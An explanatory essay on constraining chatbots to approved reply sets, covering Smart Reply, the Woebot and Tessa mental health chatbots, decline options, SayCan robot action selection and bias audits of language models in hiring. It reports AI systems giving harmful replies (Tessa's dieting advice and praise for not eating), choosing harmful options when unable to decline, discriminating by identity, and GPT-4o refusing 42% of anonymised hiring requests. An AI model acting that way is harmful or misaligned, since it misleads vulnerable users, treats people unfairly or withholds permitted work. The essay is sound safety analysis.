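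Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) reports that an early prototype suggested "I love you" in answer to almost anything. People write this so often that it was a good guess whenever the model was unsure. The engineers corrected for this by dividing each reply's probability by a measure of how common the reply was in general. Holtzman and colleagues later tested a similar correction on GPT-3.

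This changed the ranking of replies but not necessarily the set of possible replies. "I love you" was one of the groups that the researchers had named by hand, and it is a good answer to some emails. Stricter vetting of the list would have solved the problem only if Google had been willing to remove the reply. Users had to tap a suggestion before anyone else saw it, which limited the harm.

### How much people used it, and what replaced it

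In 2016, people used Smart Reply for 10% of the replies they sent from phones in Inbox, the Google email app where it first appeared. By May 2017, the figure had risen to about 12%, according to *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017).

This required a large set of replies. On an average day, the system suggested about 12,900 different replies, and people used 4,115 of them. Even so, only a small fraction of the messages in the training data had received a reply that was in the set word for word. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once, so a list of common sentences would not include them. Gaps in the set matter little in an email app, where the user can type a reply instead, but a tenant asking a chatbot about a broken boiler cannot supply the missing answer.

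Google has since moved to replies written by a language model. *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) explains that users sometimes want to say more than "Sounds good to me!" In January 2026, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced Suggested Replies, an update that matches the user's writing style. Users can still edit a suggestion before sending it, according to Google's help pages. Google apparently decided that a fixed set was too limiting when a person would check every message anyway.

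### The Woebot trial

Usually no one checks a chatbot's replies before they reach the user, so the case for approving them in advance is stronger. The closest thing to a direct test is a trial of Woebot, a chatbot that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. In autumn 2023, Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 160 American adults to use, for two weeks, either a rules-based version or one in which a language model wrote some of the replies (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, 2025).

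The generative version heavily restricted its model. A classifier checked each message for signs that the user might harm themselves or someone else, and the software never sent flagged messages to the model. Another classifier caught off-topic messages. The prompt included instructions not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words. Microsoft's content filter checked each reply, and the software then checked the reply's format and looked for banned words. The trial therefore compared scripted replies with heavily filtered generated ones, not with open generation.

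| Result | Generative version | Rules-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 | 79 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |
| User's problem reflected accurately | 98% (286 of 292) | 69% (178 of 258) |
| Average satisfaction score | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |

After the trial, two members of the research team read all 2,207 generated replies. They found none of the four failures the team had defined beforehand: giving advice, giving a diagnosis, using offensive language and answering an off-topic question.

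Zero failures does not mean a failure rate of zero. If every reply has the same independent chance *p* of failing, the highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty is given by

$$(1-p)^{2207} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/2207} \approx 0.0014$$

or about 0.14%. A service that sent a million replies at that rate would have about 1,400 failures. The replies weren't really independent either, since they came from only 81 people, and one unusual user can cause several failures. If the calculation counts people instead of replies, up to 3.6% of users could meet a failure within two weeks.

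The reviewers also found four replies that broke none of the rules but that they considered undesirable. In three of them, all from one user's session, the model answered in Spanish after the user wrote in Spanish. Campellone and colleagues later call these three a "guardrail break", which seems inconsistent with their count of zero. The fourth went to someone who said only that they felt hungover. The model replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This reply passed every filter, though a professional writer would be unlikely to put it in a script for a mental health app.

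The chatbot restated each user's problem and asked whether it had understood correctly. Users said yes 98% of the time with the generative version and 69% of the time with the rules-based version, which was the largest difference between the two. The gap is too big to be chance, even though some people answered more than once. It probably doesn't reflect a general enthusiasm for AI, because participants couldn't tell which version they had. When asked to guess, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rules-based group were right. If they had only two options, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version.

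But the rules-based version used older software to sort each problem into a category before replying, so the gap doesn't show that scripted replies are bad at reflecting problems. A current language model choosing from the same script might well have sorted more of them correctly. The generative version is also out of date, since most of it ran on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

The other results are weak evidence either way. Campellone and colleagues didn't recruit enough people to detect differences between the groups, and they report no measure of whether anyone's mental health improved. They excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or currently planned to, the users most likely to expose a dangerous reply. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health, which makes the chatbot, and members of the team judged the replies.

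### Tessa before and after generative answers

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. University researchers wrote its replies, and the company X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran it. It had failures with both scripted and generated text.

#### Scripted praise for harmful answers

The scripted version of Tessa sometimes encouraged the behaviour it was meant to prevent. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." The scripted reply called it "awesome" that she could recognise such a moment and promised to help her feel that good more often. When Tessa asked another user for a small healthy eating goal, she wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told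 her to pat herself on the back.

These replies would look harmless on a list. The writers had expected positive answers, so they wrote warm responses. When the team found the problem, they replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used a classifier to send different replies to positive and negative answers. The user who planned not to eat would now get a reply thanking her for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this reply, though it no longer praises her plan, doesn't challenge it.

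Reviewers spent at most 60 hours over six months reading the transcripts, and after 10 March 2020 they found only minor errors in another 26,305 lines of comments. Repairs are unusually effective with a fixed set of replies, because rewriting a bad reply removes it from every future conversation. A developer who finds one bad reply from a generative chatbot still has to guess what else the model might write.

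A 2023 commentary, *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it used an AI algorithm to detect the tone of messages, and treats its inappropriate replies as evidence of this. The argument about tone detection is fair, and Chan and colleagues also call their chatbot a hybrid. But the replies seem to be poor evidence, because people had written the misplaced praise in advance and the team relied on the tone classifier to help prevent it.

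Despite these faults, the scripted program seems to have helped people. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which Tessa was effective. It also reports that survey respondents who used JEM, another rule-based chatbot, were highly satisfied.

#### Dieting advice in 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it can be dangerous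 for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

The researchers hadn't written that advice. In 2022, Cass had added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used a generative model to write new replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of Tessa's designers, said the version her team built and tested could not have gone "off the rails".

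NEDA and Cass disagree about who approved the change. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, told Michigan Public that the feature was part of a systems upgrade and that NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that nobody had told the charity about the changes and that it would never have approved them. The Daily Beast's *NEDA Was Unaware About Chatbot's AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue* reports that she also told the Wall Street Journal that Cass had not consulted NEDA. The contract might settle the matter, but neither side quotes it in its statements.

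NEDA had first said, in a statement to Cheddar's *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and that somebody had hacked the chatbot. This fits the claim that NEDA didn't know about the upgrade, because an attack would have seemed the obvious explanation if it believed that Tessa could only repeat a script.

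A list of approved replies is much less useful if nobody can say who approved each one, and the origin of Tessa's scripted text is disputed. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa had told her to choose fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws says this came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it.

Thompson told VentureBeat that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 recent messages, or about 25, had been "off messaging", during a surge of traffic that she blamed on people trying to trick the chatbot (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). If Woebot's generated replies had been bad at the same rate, there would still have been about an 11% chance of finding no bad replies among the 2,207 in its trial.

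NEDA could have detected the first generated answer by keeping its own copy of the approved replies and automatically comparing Tessa's messages with it. This check does not require judging whether a reply is harmful, and it would work just as well if a hacker, rather than an upgrade, had changed the replies. It cannot be used on a generative chatbot, whose replies are supposed to be new.

### Evidence from other mental health chatbots

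*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 11 countries. Most of the chatbots had some technical protection, usually fine-tuning (12 studies) or instructions in the prompt (9). Far fewer had people monitoring for problems during use. Only two studies described formal monitoring for adverse events, and none defined an adverse event.

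The Woebot trial was one of the two. In the other, clinicians supervised every reply from the chatbot Therabot and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. Most developers of the chatbots with no recorded incidents weren't looking for them systematically, so Therabot was not necessarily more dangerous. One of those chatbots, HopeBot, gave generic reassurance in response to simulated suicidal messages.

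Some developers used scripted text only where mistakes would be most serious. In one chatbot, when software detected signs of suicide risk or self-harm, it bypassed ChatGPT and sent a fixed reply with details of crisis lines. This fixes the wording of the most important replies and lets the model generate the rest. The weak point is the detector, because a message that it wrongly treats as safe goes to the model like any other.

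The review excluded scripted chatbots, so it can't show whether they are safer. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied the safety of scripted chatbots, largely because a fixed script seemed unlikely to produce surprises. Tessa praised users who weren't eating, which suggests that this assumption was too optimistic.

There is better evidence that generated replies can be more useful. Izumi, Tanaka and colleagues had healthy Japanese volunteers talk through a personal problem with one of five chatbots in *Response Generation for Cognitive Behavioral Therapy with Large Language Models* (2024). All five opened with the same questions. One then asked six scripted questions, such as what the worst possible outcome would be, while others used replies from a language model. The researchers received 86 valid responses.

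| Chatbot | Participants | Reduction in bad mood | Empathy (0 to 10) | Trust (0 to 10) | Consistency (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions | 24 | 28% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Small model trained on counselling chats | 14 | 22% | 6.9 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 44% | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

GPT-4 did significantly better than the script on mood, empathy and trust. The smaller model did no better than the script on mood or trust and was significantly less consistent, so generated text doesn't always improve on a script. The groups were small, and the scripted questions appeared instantly, which made some people feel that the chatbot hadn't considered what they wrote. A short delay might have improved the script's scores. The script asked the same questions whatever the user said, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done at choosing from a large set of prepared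 replies.

### Drafting replies offline for experts to approve

Izumi and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A language model writes replies for many different situations before the chatbot goes into use. Experts edit or reject them, and the chatbot can send only those that remain. When no reply suits a message, an expert uses the model to draft a new one for next time. Woebot Health already had a policy of sending only replies that its experts had designed, and drafting replies this way would make such a set much easier to expand.

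The landlord could start with last year's messages from tenants. A language model would sort them into a few hundred situations and draft five replies to each, and an employee would delete duplicates and correct mistakes. The employee should also record when each reply is allowed. "An engineer will call tomorrow" might be fine for a dripping tap, but the software should remove it from the candidate replies whenever a message mentions gas. Messages with no suitable reply would go to a person, and then onto a list for the next round of drafting.

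Vetting reusable replies in advance requires far less checking than approving replies one at a time. Spending 30 seconds on each of 100,000 drafts a year would take an employee 833 hours, while approving 2,000 reusable replies at a minute each would take 33 hours. Hospitals have tried approving replies individually, with models drafting answers to patients' messages and clinicians checking each one. A 2026 review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found that clinicians in real trials used few of the drafts, edited nearly all those they used, and didn't consistently save time.

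The clinicians, though, have the patient's message in front of them. Someone who approves replies in advance has to imagine every message that each reply might follow. Tessa's writers ran into the same difficulty, and better drafts don't remove it.

A team that lets a model expand the set may also no longer know everything in it. *From Words and Exercises to Wellness* (Elahimanesh, Salehi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Farsi mental health chatbot that follows a fixed flowchart and picks its replies from a pool of 152,000. The researchers started with 5,598 translated sentences, added more from GPT-3.5, and filtered the results by hand, leaving about one and a half times as many. A second model then rewrote each sentence many times to sound more empathetic. The researchers do not report checking every rewrite, which would have taken 422 hours at ten seconds each.

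If someone had read a sample of 3,000 rewrites and found nothing wrong, up to 0.1% of the pool, or about 150 replies, could still have been bad, by the same calculation as for Woebot. To keep the conversation fresh, the Farsi chatbot chose at random half the time from the replies for the current step in the flowchart, so each of those replies had to suit anything a user might write at that point. Restricting the chatbot to the pool guaranteed much less than it would have if people had read every reply.

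The 51 volunteers who tried the chatbot for ten days gave it an average rating of 7.5 out of 10. Eight of their comments were requests for more open conversation, and four were complaints about rigid answers, despite the large pool of replies. A separate part of the chatbot answered questions about the therapy from 140 handwritten pairs of questions and answers. When the researchers reworded questions already in the collection, it found the right answer 80% of the time. The rest of the time, it presumably gave an accurate answer to a different question. Current models match questions much better, but even perfect matching can only return answers that someone has already written.

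### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a current language model writing its own filtered replies with the same model choosing from a large approved set. Olisaeloka and colleagues, whose search ended in July 2025 and may have missed some recent work, call for trials of generative chatbots against rule-based ones. But such a trial would repeat a weakness of the Woebot study. The generative chatbot would both understand messages better and reply more freely, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. Using the same model in both groups would solve this problem.

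Until someone runs that trial, the case for approved replies rests mainly on the logical guarantee. The guarantee is a good argument as far as wording is concerned, since a chatbot that could send only approved text would not have recommended a calorie deficit to Maxwell unless an expert had put that advice on the list. The evidence on coverage is against approved replies. Smart Reply offered no suggestions for most emails, and the scripted Woebot misinterpreted almost a third of the problems that people described. Generated replies did better on usefulness in the small GPT-4 study, but users in the Woebot trial were about equally satisfied with both versions.

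A trial that could settle the question of safety would have to be large. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of replies needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A trial would need about 47,000 replies in each group to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The Woebot trial collected about 27 generated replies per person, so each group would need more than 1,700 people, and more still because replies to the same person aren't independent.

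The researchers would also have to count approved replies that didn't fit the message, or the fixed set would look safer than it was. They should follow up cases where the chatbot declined to answer, because a chatbot that passed every difficult message to a person would never write anything harmful but could leave someone in crisis on a Friday night waiting until Monday for a reply.

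## How a permitted choice can still do harm

Restricting a model to a fixed set of outputs controls their wording, but a civil output can still hurt someone. It may be unsuitable as a reply to a particular message, or be the least bad option in a set with no good ones. The model may also choose it more often for some groups of people than for others.

### Harmless replies to the wrong message

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways in which a chatbot can harm people. Limiting the chatbot to a fixed set of civil responses prevents only one of them.

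| Name | What happens | Does a civil candidate set prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator effect | The chatbot produces harmful text itself | Yes |
| Yea-sayer effect | The chatbot agrees with something harmful that the user wrote, or responds to it badly | No |
| Impostor effect | The chatbot gives unsafe advice, as if it were an expert, where a mistake could injure someone | No |

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which abused feminists in 2016, is an example of the instigator effect. Dinan and colleagues illustrate the yea-sayer effect with the reply "I agree with you!", which is friendly by itself but endorses abuse if it follows a hateful statement. Google's Smart Reply has the same problem with "Sounds good", one of its groups of replies. "Sounds good" suits an invitation to lunch, but if a colleague writes that the team should stop hiring Muslims, a user who taps it endorses the proposal.

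One example of the impostor effect comes from a 2018 test of voice assistants by Bickmore and colleagues. A participant told Apple's Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, for back pain, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri replied that it had set a "chronic back pain" alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean that drinking was safe until ten, a mistake that Bickmore's team judged could be fatal. Siri's reply fits a template with slots for the alarm's name and time, and a reviewer checking that template in advance would have approved it.

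Whether an output is harmful also depends on the audience. An early version of a chatbot called Alana read out a Washington Post article with the line "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is fine for adults but not for small children.

Filtering the training data doesn't solve this problem. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered conversations wrote less offensive text but still responded inappropriately to abuse. They conclude that a chatbot has to recognise dangerous situations and act on them, for instance by consulting a human expert.

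#### Approving pairs of message and reply

The landlord could sort tenants' messages into 40 kinds, such as "asks for an appointment" and "mentions gas", and record which replies are allowed for each kind. With 200 replies, one person would need about 22 hours to approve or reject all 8,000 pairs of message kind and reply, at ten seconds a pair.

A message can belong to several kinds at once, so the software should offer only the replies that the landlord has approved for all of them. If $K(x)$ is the set of kinds that apply to message $x$, and $R_k$ is the set of replies approved for kind $k$, the candidate set for that message is

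$$R(x) = \bigcap_{k \in K(x)} R_k$$

A tenant might write, "Can someone come on Tuesday? The kitchen smells of gas." The landlord has approved "Yes, sure" for messages about appointments but not for messages about gas, so the software removes that reply from the list. If a message fits none of the 40 kinds of message, the software can choose from a few replies that are safe after any message.

This protection is weaker than the guarantee for the set as a whole, because it depends on a classifier to identify the kind of message. If 50 messages a year mention a gas leak and the classifier misses 2% of them, one tenant a year gets a reply from the wrong list. A search for the word "gas" would catch most of these misses. Word lists are a poor way to find abuse, but most people who smell gas use the word, and a false alarm about a gas bill does little harm.

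The classifier also needs the whole conversation as input, because a "Yes" that suits a tenant's latest message may be a terrible answer if the tenant mentioned the smell two messages earlier.

#### Staying silent

For some messages, such as news of a death, a product may do best to suggest nothing. Smart Reply's classifier was trained without labels for sensitive subjects. A developer who wants no suggestions on those subjects should have people label them directly. Such labels would also have helped with the early prototype, which tended to suggest "I love you" to almost anyone.

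A chatbot has to reply, but it can use a fixed response. Dinan and colleagues describe a comparison by Jing Xu and colleagues (2020) of several ways to make a chatbot safer. The most successful method sent a prepared response whenever a classifier flagged either the user's message or the model's reply. Checking the user's message is essential because a reply like "I agree with you!" can endorse something offensive, but a filter that reads only the reply would find nothing to flag.

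Sending only a fixed message can also do harm. A tenant who receives one still needs a person to read the original. If the classifier treats every mention of being gay as a sensitive subject, as early toxicity classifiers more or less did, gay users will unfairly get worse service than everyone else.

### When the list has no good option

*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that refuse a harmful request when they can write freely may choose one of several harmful options when they have no way to decline.

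A fixed set of outputs can also lack a good option when neither the system's designers nor its users intend harm. Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord's repair service that the man upstairs has threatened her with a knife. She needs the police, but the service's classifier can return only "urgent", which sends a plumber, or "routine", which puts her in a queue.

#### Adding a decline option

The obvious remedy is to add an option to refuse. Chen and colleagues did this and measured how often six models still gave harmful answers to 300 requests in English.

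| Model | Harmful answers, no decline option | Harmful answers, decline option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Adding a decline option to the list reduced the rate by at least 84% for the first five models. The small Llama model hardly improved. It chose the decline option only 2% of the time, although it refused in its own words another 33% of the time.

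Llama could not give those refusals in a system that restricts its output to the list. It would have to choose the decline option, which it rarely did, or one of the harmful options. A developer should therefore test the decline option with the restriction on, because a model that can still write freely may get better results than a restricted one.

#### Declining by a rule

The software can also ask an employee instead of using the model's label when a mistake would be too expensive. Suppose that labelling an emergency "routine" costs £10,000 on average, including the harm to the tenant, that an unnecessary emergency visit costs £80, and that asking an employee costs £5. If the probability that a message is urgent is *p*, the expected costs are £10,000 × *p* for "routine", £80 × (1 − *p*) for "urgent", and £5 for asking.

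| Probability that the message is urgent | Label it "routine" | Label it "urgent" | Ask an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £1 | £80 | £5 |
| 5% | £500 | £76 | £5 |
| 99% | £9,900 | £0.80 | £5 |

Asking has the lowest expected cost for any probability between 0.05% and 93.75%. A system that always returned the more probable label would mark the message in the middle row "routine", at an expected cost of £500.

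The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a model's probabilities for two labels often aren't. The landlord would have to check them against past cases, which is hard for low probabilities because 0.05% means one emergency in 2,000 messages. The £5 figure is also right only if an employee answers quickly, since a delay could cost as much as the wrong label.

Another warning sign is a low total probability for the candidate set, such as the 0.8% in the earlier boiler example. This sign is most useful when the candidates are one-word labels listed in the prompt. For longer replies, the total is usually tiny even when one of them is suitable, because people can word the same answer in many ways.

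#### A separate field for refusals

A model that refuses when it is restricted to a fixed set of outputs can cause errors in the software that reads its response. A program that expects "urgent" or "routine" and receives an apology may crash or fall back on a default. If the default is "routine", the refusal has the same harmful effect as labeling an urgent case "routine".

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a way around this. When a model refuses an unsafe request, the API returns the refusal in a separate field, so the developer's software can detect it without interpreting the text. The software can then show a fixed message or alert an employee.

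The refusal field is for unsafe requests. If a request is harmless but the model lacks the information to answer it, the format itself needs to allow an empty value. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model extracts tasks from meeting notes, and the format lets it leave the owner or due date blank if the notes don't mention one. Without that option, the model would have to name someone as the owner even when the notes don't.

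### Different choices for different people

Even when the list of permitted outputs includes a good option for every case, the model may choose it for some people and not for others. The potential harm is greatest when the options are actions.

#### How SayCan picks an action

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a system called SayCan that lets a language model control a kitchen robot. They defined 551 skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table", and used the ones that worked best. Given an instruction, the language model scores the description of every skill as a possible next step, by the same method as candidate scoring. A second model looks at the camera image and estimates whether the robot could carry out each skill at that moment. The robot performs the skill with the highest product:

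$$\text{score}(\text{skill}) = P(\text{skill} \mid \text{instruction, steps so far}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{current situation})$$

Say a user tells the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. (The numbers are invented.)

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
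| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The language model alone would make the robot reach for a sponge that isn't there. With the second factor, the robot looks for one instead. The software then adds the chosen skill, "find a sponge", to the prompt and scores all the skills again. It repeats this process until the top choice is "done".

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out successfully 74% of the time. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of its plans in the mock kitchen were correct.

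About two thirds of the errors came from the language model. It had particular trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Every skill on the list is harmless, but if the user is allergic to apples, bringing one is a harmful choice. Ahn and colleagues improved the model's handling of negation by having it write a short, unrestricted explanation before it scored the skills.

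#### Trust, distance and rescue

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) applied this scoring to decisions about people. They assumed the robot could carry out every option equally well, so only the language model's probabilities mattered. Each prompt described a person by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age, and stopped before the choice. One prompt had a rescue robot assign a person a priority of low, medium or high.

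The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both long out of date. These are some of the results for four of the tasks. They deliberately included "mute" and "gypsy", which many people consider offensive, to see how the models would react.

| Choice | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| How far to trust a co-worker in a factory | Low for blind, paralysed, "mute" and "gypsy" people | Low for Black people, people who can't speak, and ten nationalities |
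| How far away a person would want the robot to stand | Far for autistic people | Far for Jewish people and atheists |
| How great a security risk a person is | About a 50% chance of "high" for Iraqis, near zero for most others | At least a 50% chance of "high" for Black, Arab, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others |
| How soon to rescue a person | Low priority for White, atheist and able-bodied people, among others | Low priority for White, American, Kenyan and able-bodied people, among others |

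Choosing an inoffensive word such as "low" or "far" can still lead to harm. In the factory task, the level of trust would help decide how much weight the robot gives to a person's commands, so a robot that assigned low trust to a blind colleague might not stop when told to.

The models also responded differently to words with the same meaning. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of at least 80% that a "gypsy" person's office would be dirty, but a lower one for a "Romani" person's office. A robot's behaviour could therefore depend on which word someone had typed into a form.

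Choosing the most probable option can turn a tiny bias into a large one. Mistral gave almost everybody about a 35% chance of low trust, but "low" was the most probable option for only some groups. Suppose the probabilities of low, medium and high trust are 35%, 34% and 31% for one group, and 34%, 35% and 31% for another. A robot that always chooses the most probable option will assign low trust to everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Choosing at random according to these probabilities would treat the groups almost equally, but the robot's trust in any one person would depend on chance.

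Azeem and colleagues see the rescue results as mostly positive because disabled people and many minorities are more vulnerable in disasters. That is a fair argument for reaching a wheelchair user before someone who can walk out, but a much weaker one for prioritizing people by religion, since you can't tell from someone's religion whether they are trapped.

In other tasks, the model chose between two people. GPT-3.5 almost always chose the non-disabled person to carry a heavy box, whatever the other person's disability. It also strongly preferred non-disabled people to cook dinner, which many disabled people do every day. Mistral tended to choose the disabled person for both tasks.

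The study shows what can happen when a developer lets a person's identity into the prompt, but not how often developers do this. They could do it by accident, because a robot could pick up the information from a conversation or its camera.

### What audits of hiring choices found

Language models are used more often in hiring than in rescue, and researchers can test this use with thousands of applications that differ only in who seems to have sent them. Studies published in 2026 found clear bias, but not always against the same people.

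#### Higher pay for men, higher scores for women

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. The researchers gave every version to five models twice, once assigning them the role of an ordinary recruiter and once that of a senior expert with training in fairness.

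The male versions got higher salary estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year, which is below the 5% at which European pay rules can require an employer to investigate.

Names were only part of the cause, because the male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". In another test on 300 résumés, the researchers swapped the names and the wording separately. In the ordinary recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of four models, with no clear effect in the fourth. In the senior expert role, they clearly raised it in only one model. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every model in both roles.

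In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found a bias in the other direction. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, as if about one application in six had gained a point from having a woman's name. The advantage was clear in four models, but too small in Llama 3.3 to rule out chance.

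These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one study measured pay and the other measured suitability. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which is based on a 2024 thesis about models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, found both patterns. Women were about 14% more likely to get the job than men with identical résumés, but most of the models offered them less money. A company would therefore conclude that its system favoured women if it audited only hiring decisions, and men if it audited only salaries.

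#### The wording of the advertisement

The wording of the job advertisement can change the result too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The software accepted only answers in a fixed format. Women scored 6.72 and men 6.85 for jobs advertised in competitive terms, while women scored 7.53 and men 7.11 for jobs advertised in cooperative terms. The two groups of jobs also had different titles, but most of the change in women's scores remained when the researchers hid them.

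The test involving race used pairs of advertisements for the same job. One version stressed equal opportunity, and the other stressed tradition, polish and cultural fit.

| Candidate | Equal-opportunity wording | Cultural-fit wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |

The cultural-fit wording lowered Black candidates' score by 2.2 points and White candidates' by only 1.0, a difference that Kitahara and Yamaguchi emphasise. But White candidates had the lowest score under both wordings, so the cultural-fit wording only removed most of the other groups' advantage.

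The order did reverse when the models played job seekers and rated their interest in the jobs. Black personas gave higher ratings than White ones to the equal-opportunity jobs (8.48 against 8.11) and lower ratings to the cultural-fit jobs (6.88 against 7.42). The same model could therefore discriminate in a different direction when it recommends jobs to job seekers than when it recommends candidates to employers.

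### Reducing bias in the choice

#### Instructions to be fair

Telling the model not to discriminate is the simplest remedy, but the evidence that it works is weak. When Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, the advantage for women shrank only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, when models were given the role of a senior expert with fairness training, the gap was smaller in three models and larger in two.

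Gerszberg and colleagues tried asking models to be fair and asking them to give reasons, but neither worked consistently. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

#### Removing identity cues

When Hoffstedde and colleagues had software replace the names, nearly all of the advantage for women disappeared. This was bound to happen, because the male and female versions differed only in the name and were identical without it.

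Real applications contain many more clues. A résumé might mention a women's football team, a year of maternity leave or a language spoken at home. The salary study found that descriptive wording mattered even when the name stayed the same. Removing names is still worthwhile because they are irrelevant to the decision, but it is unlikely to eliminate all the bias.

Removing names can also cause a model to refuse requests. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy placeholder replaced the name, apparently because of its safety training or filters. A company that treated a refusal as a rejection would have turned away many candidates because their names had been removed.

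Some personal facts are relevant and should stay in the input. The landlord's classifier can work without Mrs Okafor's name, but it needs the facts that she is 84 and has no heating in January. Other decisions, such as rating a stranger's security risk from religion or nationality, would be unfair with any set of options, and the developer shouldn't use a model to make them.

#### Paired tests

A paired test gives the model two versions of the same case that differ in one respect, such as the name, and compares the choices. It is the most useful check for a harmful choice because the label "reject" alone doesn't reveal whether the model rejected a nurse because of her qualifications or her surname.

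Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 applications under a man's name and a woman's name. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Woman's version invited | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version invited | 260 | 40 |
| Man's version rejected | 20 | 680 |

The 940 pairs with matching outcomes reveal nothing about bias. Among the other 60, a fair system would favour each sex about 30 times. The usual statistic is

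$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} \approx 6.7$$

and a value this high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. So the system probably favours men.

Comparing totals would not have revealed this. Under the four-fifths rule that American regulators use, a selection rate below 80% of the majority's counts as evidence of discrimination, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi. Here the system invites 280 women and 300 men, a ratio of 93%, so it passes.

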